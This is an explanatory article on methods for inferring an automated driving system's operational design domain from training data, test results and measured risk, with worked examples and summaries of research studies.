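# Inferring an automated vehicle's operating domain from where its learned models perform reliably

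## What an operating domain is and why it might be inferred

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Almost every ADS works only under limited conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). For example, one feature drives on motorways in dense traffic and hands control back to a person when the jam clears, while a driverless taxi service stays inside one city centre. Engineers usually write down the ODD first, then build a system to fit it and test the result. Some now start instead with test results, training data or road experience, estimate the conditions under which a learned driving system is reliable, and use those conditions as the ODD.

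### The definition and its two jobs

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from standard J3016 of SAE International, an association of engineers. The 2021 version defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function" (reproduced in Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). These conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent, but SAE leaves the list open. An ODD is specific to one system, so two cars on the same road can have different ODDs, and changing a car's sensors can alter its ODD, as Shakeri (2024) points out in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*.

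The first purpose of an ODD is to limit where the vehicle drives. Domain exit occurs when actual conditions stop satisfying the domain, and a person or the system must then act. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) assigns that duty by level of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system prompts a person to take over. At Level 4, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without help. Level 5 has no domain limit.

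The ODD also limits what the developer has to prove. Nobody can test every driving situation, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) notes that a written domain narrows test planning to the conditions in which safe operation needs assurance. A regulatory text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, reserves the term ADS for systems that can manage every situation reasonably expected within their ODD without further input from the driver. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, as summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer describes the ODD and submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe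 for that use.

The two jobs pull against each other. A wider domain gives customers more trips and gives the developer more to prove.

### The usual order of work

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process that starts from a description of the operating environment. Safety engineers first decide what the learned component must do in that environment. They then turn this into requirements a model can meet, gather data to match those requirements, train the model, verify it and deploy it.

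*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) traces one requirement down this chain for a component that detects traffic signs. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The engineers first write an ODD. A safety analysis then gives them a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They use the camera's frame rate, the vehicle's speed and its braking distance to derive a requirement that the model detect and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. They then collect data and train the model.

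Neither procedure runs strictly in one direction. Under AMLAS, if verification shows that the model misses its requirements under some conditions, the team may retrain it, revisit the data or reconsider the requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must report when the model meets its requirements in only part of its input space, and such a report already describes a region found through testing. One obvious response is to remove the failing conditions from the ODD, though developers could fix the model instead.

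### Where learned perception strains that order

An automated vehicle's perception system turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a picture of lanes, vehicles and people, now using neural networks that learn from examples. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied how engineers define the driving contexts for such systems. They interviewed 13 people: seven at two parts suppliers, four at three car makers, one at a research company and one at the Swedish Transport Administration.

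The interviewees did not all work in the same order. Interviewee F starts from the use case, identifies the context in which it would happen, and derives the ODD from the conditions there. Interviewee K starts from an initial ODD, keeps only the use cases that fit, learns what the system can do, and then widens the ODD step by step. K's method is already partly inference, because K uses knowledge of the system's abilities to adjust the ODD.

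They also complained that nobody has an agreed way to show that an ODD is complete, that a phrase like "good weather" means different things to different teams, and that engineers often leave their assumptions about the context undocumented. Because developers don't know the right context, they begin with an ODD that is too strict and extend it only after proving safety in small increments, which takes up test time or leaves an overly cautious system on the road. One idea for improvement in 2022 was a tool that would more or less infer the domain, by taking the context, the requirements and the test cases and proposing a suitable ODD, verified by those tests.

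The study is small and most of its evidence comes from one supplier. It documents what engineers found hard but cannot show that a domain drawn from tests would be better. Still, two later interview studies found similar trouble. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, 2023) reports on ten interviews in which practitioners asked how much of their data should come from darkness, rain or snow, and had no guideline to consult. It also lists as a challenge that the design domain depends on the available data, whereas the specify-first order assumes the reverse. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One expected to start from rough requirements and, through road tests, "discover and learn exactly how we want to behave". Another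 would respond to poor results at night or in snow by selecting more training samples from those conditions. On that view, a weak spot in the ODD is a reason to improve the model, and shrinking the domain is a last resort.

An ODD is hard to define for deeper reasons than missing guidelines. Experts can often name a sensible range for a single condition, but specifying how conditions combine is much harder. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call some of these links almost impossible to define in advance, for instance when they depend on the weather, and propose constructing the ODD afterwards from recorded data. Abrecht and colleagues identify a further difficulty. People describe a domain in terms such as weather, road layout and traffic, but the network receives pixels, and no description in words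 can specify every pattern of pixels that those terms allow. Inferring the domain from test results does not solve this second problem, because the inferred region is described in the same coarse terms, and two situations that are identical in those terms may produce very different camera images.

### Attributes, scenarios and requirements

Engineers define regions within an attribute space, which is the set of all combinations of the measured conditions, or attributes, with one dimension for each. Shakeri builds a small one from road type (motorway, regional or rural) and the presence of pedestrians (yes or no), which gives six combinations. Adding speed makes the number infinite because speed is continuous. A written ODD consists of statements about attributes, such as "motorways only, no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h". Under the simplest reading, which Shakeri calls permissive, an ODD allows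 every value of any attribute it doesn't mention, so an ODD that doesn't mention rain permits any amount of it.

A scenario is a driving situation that unfolds over time, described by a set of parameter values. For example, if a lorry cuts in ahead of the vehicle, the parameters might be the lorry's speed and the gap it leaves. Many scenarios can take place at a single point of the attribute space, for example in the same rain and at the same speed, and the system may pass some and fail others.

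A performance requirement sets a measurable limit on those failures. For learned systems, the requirement has to be statistical. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one failed test of an ordinary program points to a repairable fault, whereas a neural network will always get some inputs wrong. However, whether a system meets a statistical requirement depends on the mix of tests. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs.

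Averages over a driving domain carry the same risk. Suppose that 95 of every 100 test scenarios are dry, and that the system fails 0.2% of the dry scenarios and 10% of the wet ones. Its overall failure rate is about 0.7%, which would satisfy a 1% limit even though its failure rate in wet scenarios is ten times that limit. Finding out where a system works therefore means applying the requirement locally, at each set of conditions or in small neighbourhoods of similar conditions. The competence region is the part of the space of conditions where the model meets the requirement, and its edge is the performance boundary.

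### An example with rain and speed

Consider a motorway feature with two attributes. Its developers test it in rain of 0 to 10 mm/h and at speeds of 60 to 130 km/h. They require that it fail at most 1% of scenarios at any combination of the two, and they find that it meets this limit where

$$v + 7r \le 130,$$

with the speed $v$ in km/h and the rain $r$ in mm/h. The figures are pure invention. They describe no real vehicle, and the 1% is there for easy arithmetic and is no proposal for a safety target.

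On a dry road, the feature performs reliably up to 130 km/h. Each extra millimetre of rain per hour lowers this limit by 7 km/h, so it is 95 km/h at 5 mm/h and 60 km/h at 10 mm/h. The performance boundary is a straight line between opposite corners of the tested rectangle, and the competence region is the half below it.

An expert who wrote the domain in advance might set a separate limit for each attribute. Even moderate-looking limits, such as rain up to 5 mm/h and speed up to 100 km/h, can allow conditions outside the competence region, because the corner where both limits apply gives 100 + 35 = 135. The largest rectangle that is safe throughout allows rain up to 5 mm/h and speed up to 95 km/h, and it covers only half of the area in which the feature works. The loss in service could be worse than half, because most motorway driving is dry and this rectangle forbids every dry trip above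 95 km/h. The main attraction of inferring a domain is that it can follow the sloping line, which excludes the unsafe corner without forbidding conditions in which the feature works.

In the example, the boundary is known exactly, but real developers have to estimate it from a finite number of passes and failures.

### Three regions that need not coincide

Three distinct regions are easily confused. The declared domain is the operational design domain (ODD) as the manufacturer documents it and submits it for approval. The second region contains the conditions that the data represent. The third, the competence region, contains the conditions in which the vehicle's learned models perform reliably.

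Heyn and colleagues observe that choosing a data set limits a model to the contexts in that set, often without anyone noticing. Abrecht and colleagues expect a permanent gap between the data and the declared domain, because developers can sample only a finite part of an open world whose rare events may be the dangerous ones. The data also don't show where the system performs well. A network may be trained on thousands of images of heavy rain and still fail in it. It may also perform well in conditions absent from its training data, although Weyns and Andersson (2023) note in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* that it may not be feasible to guarantee the precision of such predictions.

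In the motorway example, suppose the declared domain is the expert's first attempt, with limits of 5 mm/h of rain and 100 km/h, and the training drives contain no rain above 8 mm/h. At 100 km/h in 5 mm/h of rain, the manufacturer permits the feature to drive even though it fails too often. At 125 km/h on a dry road, the feature performs well but has to stay off. At 60 km/h in 9 mm/h of rain, it stays within the allowed failure rate despite never having trained in rain that heavy, which only the tests can reveal.

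Methods for inferring an operating domain differ in which region they estimate. Some estimate the region that encloses the data, and others estimate the conditions where measured performance is acceptable. The first kind supports a weaker claim, because a system's past exposure to similar conditions is some reason to expect good driving but does not measure how well it drives.

Tests can estimate a competence region, which becomes an ODD when the developer adopts it as the limit within which the system may drive. One might object that no test can discover an ODD, since SAE defines it by what a system is *designed* to do, and design is a matter of intention. Weyns and Andersson take nearly the opposite view, that every computing system has an ODD by its design, whether or not anyone has defined it, but the disagreement has little practical effect.

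### From test results to a monitored domain

Developers first choose the attributes and a performance requirement. They then run scenarios across the attribute space, or collect road data, and estimate the region where the system meets the requirement. Next, they check that region against held-out data, which they did not use to choose the model, the region or its thresholds. If they tested in simulation, they also need evidence that the region's boundary is the same on real roads.

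Next, the developers turn the region into a declared domain that a regulator can read, and support it with a safety case. The vehicle also needs a runtime monitor, which judges during driving whether the system is inside its domain or likely to fail. In the motorway example, the monitor would have to estimate both rain and speed, and start a handover or a safe stop before the sum passes 130. Once the vehicle is in service, the developers compare its record with the predictions from testing and widen or narrow the domain accordingly.

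## Drawing the domain around the data a system has seen

The easiest way to infer a domain is to draw a boundary around the conditions in which a system has driven or trained. The developer needs only a log of those conditions, not a record of how well the system performed, and so can also use this approach for an older system whose domain nobody wrote down.

The simplest boundary of this kind is a convex hull, the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around a set of points. Suppose a fleet has driven on bare roads at 25 °C and on 10 cm of snow at −10 °C. A convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the hull around these drives also includes 5 cm of snow at about 7 °C, even though no vehicle in the fleet has driven in such melting slush. The hull also includes any other gap or hollow in the data.

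### The kernel method

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, developed a method that follows the data more closely. They set some records aside for later and remove duplicates from the rest, because repeated readings of one condition would otherwise count as extra evidence. Each remaining record becomes an anchor point in the attribute space. Around each anchor $i$ they place a kernel, a bump-shaped function whose value, the local affinity, is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

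$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right)$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of attribute $k$ at the condition in question, $x_{ik}$ is its value at the anchor, and $w_{ik}$ is the kernel's width along that attribute.

The method bases kernel widths on the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. In dense areas, a kernel can be up to $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times as wide as this distance, where $N$ is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, the limit is about 2.6 times the median distance. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower kernel, so a single odd record extends the region only slightly.

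The combined affinity of a condition is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

The combined affinity is high if any one anchor is close, and several anchors at a moderate distance can also add up to a high value. For example, the motorway feature's log might contain two drives in rain of 5 mm/h, one at 80 km/h and one at 100 km/h. The method's default rule gives each kernel a width of about 10 km/h. A speed of 90 km/h is one width from both anchors, so each local affinity is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$ and the combined affinity is $1 - 0.393^2 \approx 0.85$. A speed of 110 km/h is one width from the nearer anchor and three from the other, so the local affinities are 0.607 and 0.011 and the combined affinity is $1 - 0.393 \times 0.989 \approx 0.61$. With a threshold of 0.7, the region includes 90 km/h and excludes 110 km/h.

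The method sets the threshold using held-out records and the share of valid conditions that the developers can tolerate excluding by mistake. If that share is 10% and there are 999 held-out records, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity among them. Conformal calibration, a statistical technique explained in a later section, then guarantees that a future record from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. This guarantee limits how often the region wrongly excludes valid conditions, but not how many bad conditions it includes.

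Developers can supply points that they know lie outside the domain, along with a maximum affinity that such points may have. The algorithm finds the outside point whose affinity exceeds this maximum by the most, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until every outside point complies. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends. The algorithm can only correct the region near the supplied points, so a hazard that nobody listed may remain inside.

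### Tests on known shapes and on aircraft

Christensen and colleagues tested whether the method recovers a domain by drawing 1,000 anchors from shapes with known edges and scoring how well it separated new points inside the shapes from those outside. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. They ran the same test on several one-class classifiers, which learn from examples of a single class and flag whatever looks different.

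| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five-dimensional shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

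The hull does badly on the two discs and the banana, where it fills in the empty space. The kernel method does well on all five shapes, but a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters, does better on every one. The kernel method's designers wanted it to produce the same region on every run, regardless of the order of the records, which makes the region easier for an assessor to check. They don't claim that it is more accurate.

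The results for the five-dimensional shape also depended heavily on the threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the region wrongly included 86% of the points outside the shape. In a separate test on this shape and two of the flat ones, regions with thresholds set on held-out records excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

The aviation tests used two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. Each already has a written domain, a simple list of ranges, so the researchers could compare it with the region inferred from recorded states (622,110 for the first system and 385,925 for the second). Over 99% of the conditions that the inferred regions accepted were inside the written domains. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, the regions contained only 59% and 46% of the test points inside the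 written domains. The loss is much larger than 10% because the 10% applies only to conditions like the recorded ones, and large parts of the written domains have no recorded data.

In another test, the researchers removed every record in which the other aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds of its closest approach, then checked whether each method still counted such conditions as inside the domain. A convex hull accepted 55% of them, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's figure fell to 0.55% when the researchers gave it the removed records as examples of points outside the domain.

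All these tests compare one region with another. None checks whether the collision-avoidance networks give good advice inside the region, and Christensen and colleagues state that their region reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The motorway example has the same problem. The log contains a drive at 100 km/h in 5 mm/h of rain, so the affinity there is 1, even though the feature fails too often in those conditions.

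### Counting familiar traffic situations

Distances between points suit attributes like rain and speed, but they are harder to apply to road layouts and the positions of other vehicles. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, count situations instead. Their team at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, wanted to recognise when a trajectory planner, the model that chooses the vehicle's path, is in a situation it has had too little training on.

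They turn each moment of a drive into a graph of the lanes, crossings and road users around the vehicle. A program then searches the graph for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection, entering a roundabout or having a vehicle ahead. Several can occur at once, so the method counts how often each combination appears in the training data. If a scene's combination appears $c$ times and the developers consider $n$ appearances sufficient, then

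$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\min(n, c)}{n}, \qquad \text{competence} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{complexity}).$$

Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and averages three scores for the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. If a combination appears 1,000 times where 2,000 would suffice, and the scene has a complexity of 0.3, the combination's competence is (1,000 / 2,000) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. Despite its name, competence doesn't measure how well the planner drives.

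To test the score, Braat and colleagues trained a planner on 179,144 scenes of driving in Singapore from the public nuPlan data set and tried it on scenes from Boston. The planner made slightly smaller errors where competence was higher. The correlations were between −0.087 and −0.103, so the score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors. The share of predictions that ended more than two metres from the true position rose between the lowest competence scores and the middle ones. In one scene with low competence, the planner correctly predicted that the vehicle would stay stopped behind the one ahead.

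The researchers suggest that their nine patterns omit important parts of the context. One may be the side of the road, since none of the patterns records that Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right. The error measure may also be a problem. Braat and colleagues measured how far the predicted path strayed from the recorded one, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found that such errors correspond poorly to how predictions affect actual driving. Still, the result gives little reason to set a vehicle's limits by this score.

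### Familiar conditions and reliable ones

Both methods assume that a model works where it has plenty of data and fails where it has little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD, or on a rare European sign that appears in few training images. It may also fail on a sign that the data cover, because training happened to produce a model that never learned it. A boundary around the data can exclude the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it would still include the sign the model never learned.

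Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate two tasks that researchers had often treated as one. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data. Out-of-model-scope detection looks for inputs that a particular model gets wrong. Two models trained on the same data share a distribution but will usually have different scopes. (The term has since acquired a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which a model relies.)

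They then asked how much safety a *perfect* detector of unfamiliar inputs would provide. They built 54 scenarios from three collections of small images and two types of network, mixing ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones: objects of new classes, blurred or brightened images, and images altered to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged all of those and no others. Even with new classes, the easiest case, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, since the network also made errors on ordinary images. With the degraded and altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one illustration, moderate brightening lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would be rejecting a correct answer four times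 out of five.

The 7% depends on the mix of images. Unfamiliar inputs are probably much rarer on an ordinary drive than in these scenarios, so familiar inputs would account for a larger share of the errors, and the perfect detector would miss more of them.

Small images differ greatly from what a vehicle's cameras record, but a later experiment with aircraft landing cameras supports the same conclusion. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. It got 20.2% of them wrong. One runtime monitor rejected images whose brightness, saturation or other simple properties were extreme compared with the training data. It rejected 19.1% of all images, but the network had been wrong on only about a fifth of those, so rejecting images at random would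 have done almost as well. A second monitor compared the network's internal signals with those from its correct detections. It caught nearly as many errors as the first and rejected fewer than half as many images that the network had got right.

The order reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The monitor based on image properties caught all of these failures, while the one based on internal signals caught about one in seventeen. But in the thickest artificial fog, the first monitor rejected two thirds of all images even though the network handled them correctly. A data-based boundary therefore seems good at catching large departures from the training data but poor at finding errors among ordinary inputs.

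Familiarity can also be measured on the features a network has learned, instead of on brightness or weather. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is no easy fix, because a network learns only the features its task requires. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a standard distance measure separated dogs from the training classes barely better than chance.

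The evidence from driving is mixed. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that steers around a construction obstacle at moderate distances but plans a collision when the obstacle is closer. Its training data contained such obstacles but almost no variety in how to change lanes around them. Whether this counts as a failure under familiar conditions depends on whether the domain lists distance as an attribute. By contrast, *Dash2Sim* (2026) reports that training on roadwork scenes from Los Angeles alone improved path prediction in 15 of 16 other cities, though the predictions may still not be good enough to drive on. According to *Closing the Loop* (2025), models that predict the motion of other road users lost little accuracy on an unfamiliar data set but much more in highly interactive scenes. It attributes the larger loss partly to rare events, so unfamiliarity may still contribute.

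The best support for the assumption comes from *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which scores how far a vehicle's recent motion departs from the training data. In simulated driving, with 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in collision, the score flagged failures of a learned driving policy very accurately when the task was merging. According to the paper, this task is easy because safe and colliding merges look clearly different. Unfamiliarity can thus be a useful warning where failures look unusual, but a developer would have to establish that for each system.

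### Uses of a data-based region

A region drawn around data can still show where evidence is missing. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues give the example of a take-off system specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above. Developers of a road vehicle could compare its declared domain with their data in the same way, then either record more drives in the conditions that lack data or remove those conditions from the domain.

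Kaakai and colleagues also warn that conditions can look familiar only because the domain lacks an attribute. For example, if a log records only rain and speed, a drive into low sun can look the same as one under cloud. A region drawn from the data can't reveal the missing attribute.

If the anchors are test runs instead of training drives, the region shows where test results can support an estimate of performance. A low failure rate on dry motorways is little evidence of how the system will perform in snow, and a low affinity would show where a developer is extrapolating.

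Finally, knowing even a little about a model's performance improves such a region. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Monitors usually treat all training images as examples of safe inputs, but the misclassified ones tend to be outliers that stretch the boundary. Leaving out the misclassified images when fitting one simple monitor raised the average share of errors it caught across the 54 scenarios from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms. The gain is small, but it came from removing few images, and it required the researchers to record where the model had failed.

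## Drawing the domain around conditions where measured risk is acceptable

To draw a domain around the conditions in which a system drives well, developers have to record how often it fails as well as where it has driven. They choose attributes that describe the driving conditions, run tests across the attribute space, divide that space into parts and estimate the risk in each. They then join the parts where the risk is below a limit to form the domain. Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, applied this idea to a simple forward collision avoidance system. Each relevant condition is one dimension of a "conditional hyperspace", and the edge of the ODD separates sets of conditions with acceptable risk from the rest.

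Risk can be the failure rate alone, or it can also include how bad each failure would be. For cars with lane-keeping systems, *An empirical analysis to assess the operational design domain* combines an objective measure of driving risk with a subjective one based on the driver's behaviour, trust and awareness of the situation.

### Choosing the attributes

Developers can find attributes by starting from a hazard. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They started from the car failing to detect an object, listed the events that lead to this hazard or follow from it, and used the conditions that affect each event as the attributes. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, speed and the curvature of the road. Braking depends on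 speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or loose.

Another starting point is a legal requirement. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024) derived from a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping that a car travelling at 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In simulation, a single camera had a range of 204.8 metres by day but only 135 metres on an unlit night, so they added a ban on night driving to the ODD. A camera combined with lidar reached 193.4 metres at night and would not need that restriction.

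The statement forbids night driving at every speed up to 130 km/h, which is more than the measurement supports. The required range varies with speed, so the camera might have enough range at night for a slower car. Even a sufficient range doesn't guarantee good driving, since the system may fail to recognise something within that range.

### Grids, trees and rule lists

The simplest way to divide the attribute space is with a fixed grid. For the motorway feature from the first section, cells of 2 mm/h by 10 km/h divide the tested rectangle into 35 parts. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one cell is at most 1%, the developers need 299 random scenarios without a failure, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. All 35 cells would need 10,465 scenarios, and a third attribute with ten levels would raise this to more than 100,000. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers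 Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives an example with a much finer grid, which divides a square of two attributes into 62,500 cells.

A grid gives no estimate for a cell without tests, so gaps in the evidence stay visible. Within a cell, however, the developers assume that tested and untested points have the same failure rate. Wiesbrock calls a similar assumption the uniformity hypothesis, under which engineers should keep dividing classes of situations until the failure rate is probably equal throughout each class. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

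The motorway feature is a case where the assumption is wrong. The performance boundary splits the cell from 4 to 6 mm/h and 90 to 100 km/h in half. If the feature fails in 0.2% of scenarios on the good side and 1.6% on the bad side, the cell's overall failure rate is 0.9%. The cell therefore falls under a 1% limit, and the domain includes conditions where the feature fails in 1.6% of scenarios.

A decision tree puts the divisions where the results change. It consists of questions about the attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. A learning algorithm chooses the questions so that tests in the same final group, or leaf, have similar failure rates. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, trained a tree on 1.2 million simulated results from a pedestrian detector, with the weather varied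 evenly. They then used about 400,000 separate results, with weather drawn from ten years of German observations, to set an upper limit on each leaf's error rate at 99.99% confidence. The tree almost never understated the errors on a further 400,000 results.

The drawback is that the estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, including fuzzy trees, in which a case near a division belongs partly to both sides. All five understated the errors far more than the ordinary tree did, so the ordinary tree's estimates were more trustworthy in this study despite the jumps.

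Trees require a stronger assumption about untested conditions than grids do. A leaf covers every condition that matches the answers leading to it, however far that condition is from the nearest test. If the wettest test had 10 mm/h of rain, a leaf for "rain above 8 mm/h" also covers rain of 50 mm/h. Developers can catch this by checking each leaf against an affinity map of the test runs, like the one in the previous section.

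A rule list turns the leaves into sentences that people can read and edit, such as "if rain is above 5 mm/h, then speed must be below 95 km/h". Editing can introduce overlaps and omissions, so the list also needs a default for conditions that match no rule, and the treatment of those conditions depends entirely on that default.

For some components, engineers can replace the assumption with a proof. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) presents EPIcuRus, a tool that infers conditions on a component's inputs and uses model checking, an automated form of proof, to check whether the component always meets its requirement under those conditions. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) also learns conditions with a decision tree and refines them by searching for counterexamples. Both methods need a formal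 model of the component. They suit a controller with a few input signals much better than a network that interprets camera images. Developers have to rely on tests for such a network.

### From a map to a bounded-risk portion

Lee and colleagues proposed a risk-based method for whole vehicles in 2020. Eichenseer and colleagues describe it as using statistical data and a preset risk threshold to establish the ODD. Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) set out the steps in a related patent application, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*. They object to the practice of choosing an area for business reasons, testing there with a safety driver, and then claiming the whole area as the ODD however often the driver had to intervene.

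The method starts with a proposed map and a proposed range of environmental conditions. The map consists of road segments, which join up into routes. For each segment, the developers record which types of object a vehicle may meet and how likely each one is. A traffic light is either there or not, so its probability is 1 or 0, while pedestrians and lorries have probabilities in between. The developers also gather sensor data for each segment under each condition. They can drive a survey vehicle there by hand, simulate the road, or alter existing recordings, for instance by darkening camera images.

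Next, they run the ADS on these data and calculate a risk for each combination of road and conditions:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i \text{severity}_i \times \text{exposure}_i \times \text{likelihood of failure}_i$$

The sum runs over the types of object. Severity is the expected loss, in money or another unit, if the system reacts wrongly to an object of that type. Exposure is how often the vehicle meets that type, and the likelihood of failure comes from the evaluation. The combinations whose risk is below the threshold form the "bounded-risk portion" of the proposed conditions, which becomes the ODD. In the patent's example, one city block is included in clear, cloudy and lightly rainy weather, while a stretch of Highway 10 is included only in clear or cloudy weather. A single weather limit for the whole map would either exclude the block in light rain or include the highway in light rain.

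The patent describes three ways to apply the threshold. The first sets separate risk limits for localisation (working out where the vehicle is), perception and planning, and removes road segments and conditions where the risk exceeds any of them. The second adds the three risks and compares the total with a single limit. The third measures the failures of the whole system without dividing it into modules.

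Limiting each module's risk separately can produce a different domain from limiting the total. Suppose a segment has risks of $5 for localisation, $1 for perception and $1 for planning. Separate limits of $3 would exclude it because of localisation, while a total limit of $9 would include it. Measuring the whole system captures failures that compound each other, such as a small position error that causes trouble only when the planner also leaves little room.

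Whether a road meets the risk limit also depends on how much of it is assessed at once. Lee and colleagues usually calculate a route's risk by adding up the risks of its segments. Four segments at $0.30 each would pass a $1 limit separately, but a trip along all four has a risk of $1.20. Developers therefore have to apply the limit to whole routes or state it per kilometre.

Exposure has the largest effect on the result. Lee and colleagues point out in their patent that a system for divided highways could be poor at detecting pedestrians and still stay below the risk threshold, because it would rarely meet any. Suppose, with invented figures, that hitting a pedestrian has a severity of $5 million. A highway system that meets one pedestrian per million trips and fails to react to one in five has a risk of $1 per trip. A city system that meets one pedestrian per trip and fails to react to one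 in a million has a risk of $5 per trip. The highway system has the lower risk, but a driver who steps out of a broken-down car in front of it still faces a one-in-five chance that it will fail to react.

### Graded results and generated ODD statements

Other researchers aim to produce an ODD that people can read. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp, 2024) treats the driving feature as a black box and looks for operating conditions in which the feature meets its requirements, using fuzzy behaviour oracles to judge its behaviour.

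In software testing, an oracle determines whether a result is correct. An ordinary oracle returns pass or fail, while a fuzzy one can return a score between 0 and 1. For a lane change, a gap of two seconds to the car behind might score 1, a gap of 1.5 seconds 0.5, and a gap of one second 0. These scores distinguish narrow passes from comfortable ones, which pass-or-fail results don't. However, somebody has to choose the scale and the lowest acceptable score, and both choices affect where the domain's boundary lies. On this scale, raising the minimum score from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the required gap from 1.5 to 1.8 seconds.

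Salvi and colleagues describe the operating conditions in interpretable terms, which lets them generate conditional ODD statements semi-automatically. An international standard, *Road Vehicles*, allows ODD statements to include conditions, exclude them, or make one depend on another. For example, a conditional statement might allow lane changes in rain only below 80 km/h. Such statements can follow a sloping boundary more closely than separate limits on rain and speed. Salvi and colleagues' method also lets developers update the ODD after the feature is in service, for instance when they change its learned components.

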